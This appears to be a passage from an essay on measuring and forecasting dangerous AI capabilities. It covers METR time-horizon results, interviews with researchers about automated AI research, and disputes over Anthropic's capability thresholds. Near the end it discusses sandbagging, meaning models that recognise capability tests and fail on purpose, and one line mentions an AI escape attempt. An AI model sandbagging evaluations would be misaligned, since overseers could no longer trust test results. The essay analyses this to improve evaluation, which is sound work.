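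Then the models began to exceed what the tasks could measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That capability is close to one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend to governments.

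*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

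Progress also varies between fields. In July 2025 METR compared nine existing sets of tests, including mathematics, programming, simulated robotics and Tesla's driving software. Time horizons for software and reasoning were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Someone who judged AI by its driving would have missed how quickly it was improving at the skills that hacking and AI research require.

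Another weakness of the time horizon is that a straight line on METR's graph does not mean that AI is improving in equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizon from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

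The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most of them were hacking contests or machine-learning work, which companies train their models to do. This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of AI ability in general. It matters less for forecasting danger, since hacking and AI research are two of the abilities that worry forecasters.

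Forecasts of dangerous AI should give more weight to reliability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because this would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A 50% horizon provides little evidence about whether an AI could carry out a plan that allows no retries, such as an escape attempt. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. METR (2026) notes that to estimate that speedup, someone would have to measure how long people spend instructing the models and checking what they produce.

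### What would change researchers' minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. When asked what milestones they expected and what evidence would change their minds, 22 gave relevant answers. Eight mentioned coding, often citing METR's time horizon, and five mentioned demonstrations such as a new algorithm or a model trained entirely by AI.

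Some of the milestones are specific enough to check against the end of 2026.

| Milestone from the interviews | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Very probably passed |
| A model completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Near or passed, if the horizon has kept doubling every four months |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | No sign of it; METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 |
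| Models can judge research ideas in a field new to them | Doubtful, given how poorly they did on METR's judgement tasks |

The evidence for the first milestone is indirect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A formal proof is code that a computer checks in full, and this one is almost certainly far longer than 10,000 lines. The professor who proposed the milestone had reasoned that a model that reached it could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build AI.

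These milestones are much closer to a threat model than playing chess or changing nappies, but some are better than others. Writing correct code was the easiest to specify, and models probably reached that milestone while they were still poor at choosing what to work on. Fifteen of the researchers had foreseen this difference, and many expected that coming up with good ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

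One forecaster described the general difficulty with using such milestones as limits: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. A test score is easy to check, but a company can reach it without coming any closer to runaway progress. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry better, but nobody knows how to measure it. Several researchers preferred to make companies report their progress. Reporting would also help outside forecasters, because 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for their own use, where outsiders can't see them.

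### Old faults in new indicators

Nobody agrees on when machines first passed the Turing test, and people disagree about company thresholds for some of the same reasons. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that the company doesn't explain what higher score would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, and at some point one will overcome the remaining weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Anthropic held the same judgement about the previous model "with some uncertainty" in its September report, *System Card* (2026).

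However, the company doesn't rely on that judgement alone. It gives the public only Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with strong biology safeguards, and makes organisations apply for access to Mythos. These precautions reduce the harm that could result from a late verdict on CB-2.

The dispute over automated AI research is sharper because Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. One way to cross the current threshold is for AI to double the rate of AI progress, fitting two years' normal progress into one. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

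In July Anthropic added that AI has not crossed the line if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 therefore doesn't settle the matter, because it compares Anthropic with a hypothetical Anthropic without AI, while the threshold concerns whether progress is actually accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz goes further and objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the line.

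Anthropic had a good reason for the July change, since it wants the threshold to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster, and steady progress is not a sign of that. But it made the change only a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed, and it sells the models, so it has an interest in where the threshold is set. Unlike most people affected by the AI effect, though, Anthropic recorded the date of the change and its reasons for it, and it gave METR enough private information to disagree with it in public.

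Some revisions are clearly justified. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. The following year Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, was not dangerous enough to require those safeguards, and that it should lead to further testing instead. If thresholds could never be revised, such mistakes would remain.

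Unlike a chess program in a match, a model in a dangerous-capability test may recognise the test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training might force a model to reveal abilities that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws, but it can't do this for a kind of attack that no one has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

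Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if a model with the ability would deliberately fail half the tests it could have passed, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 6%, while a positive result would still raise it to 33%.
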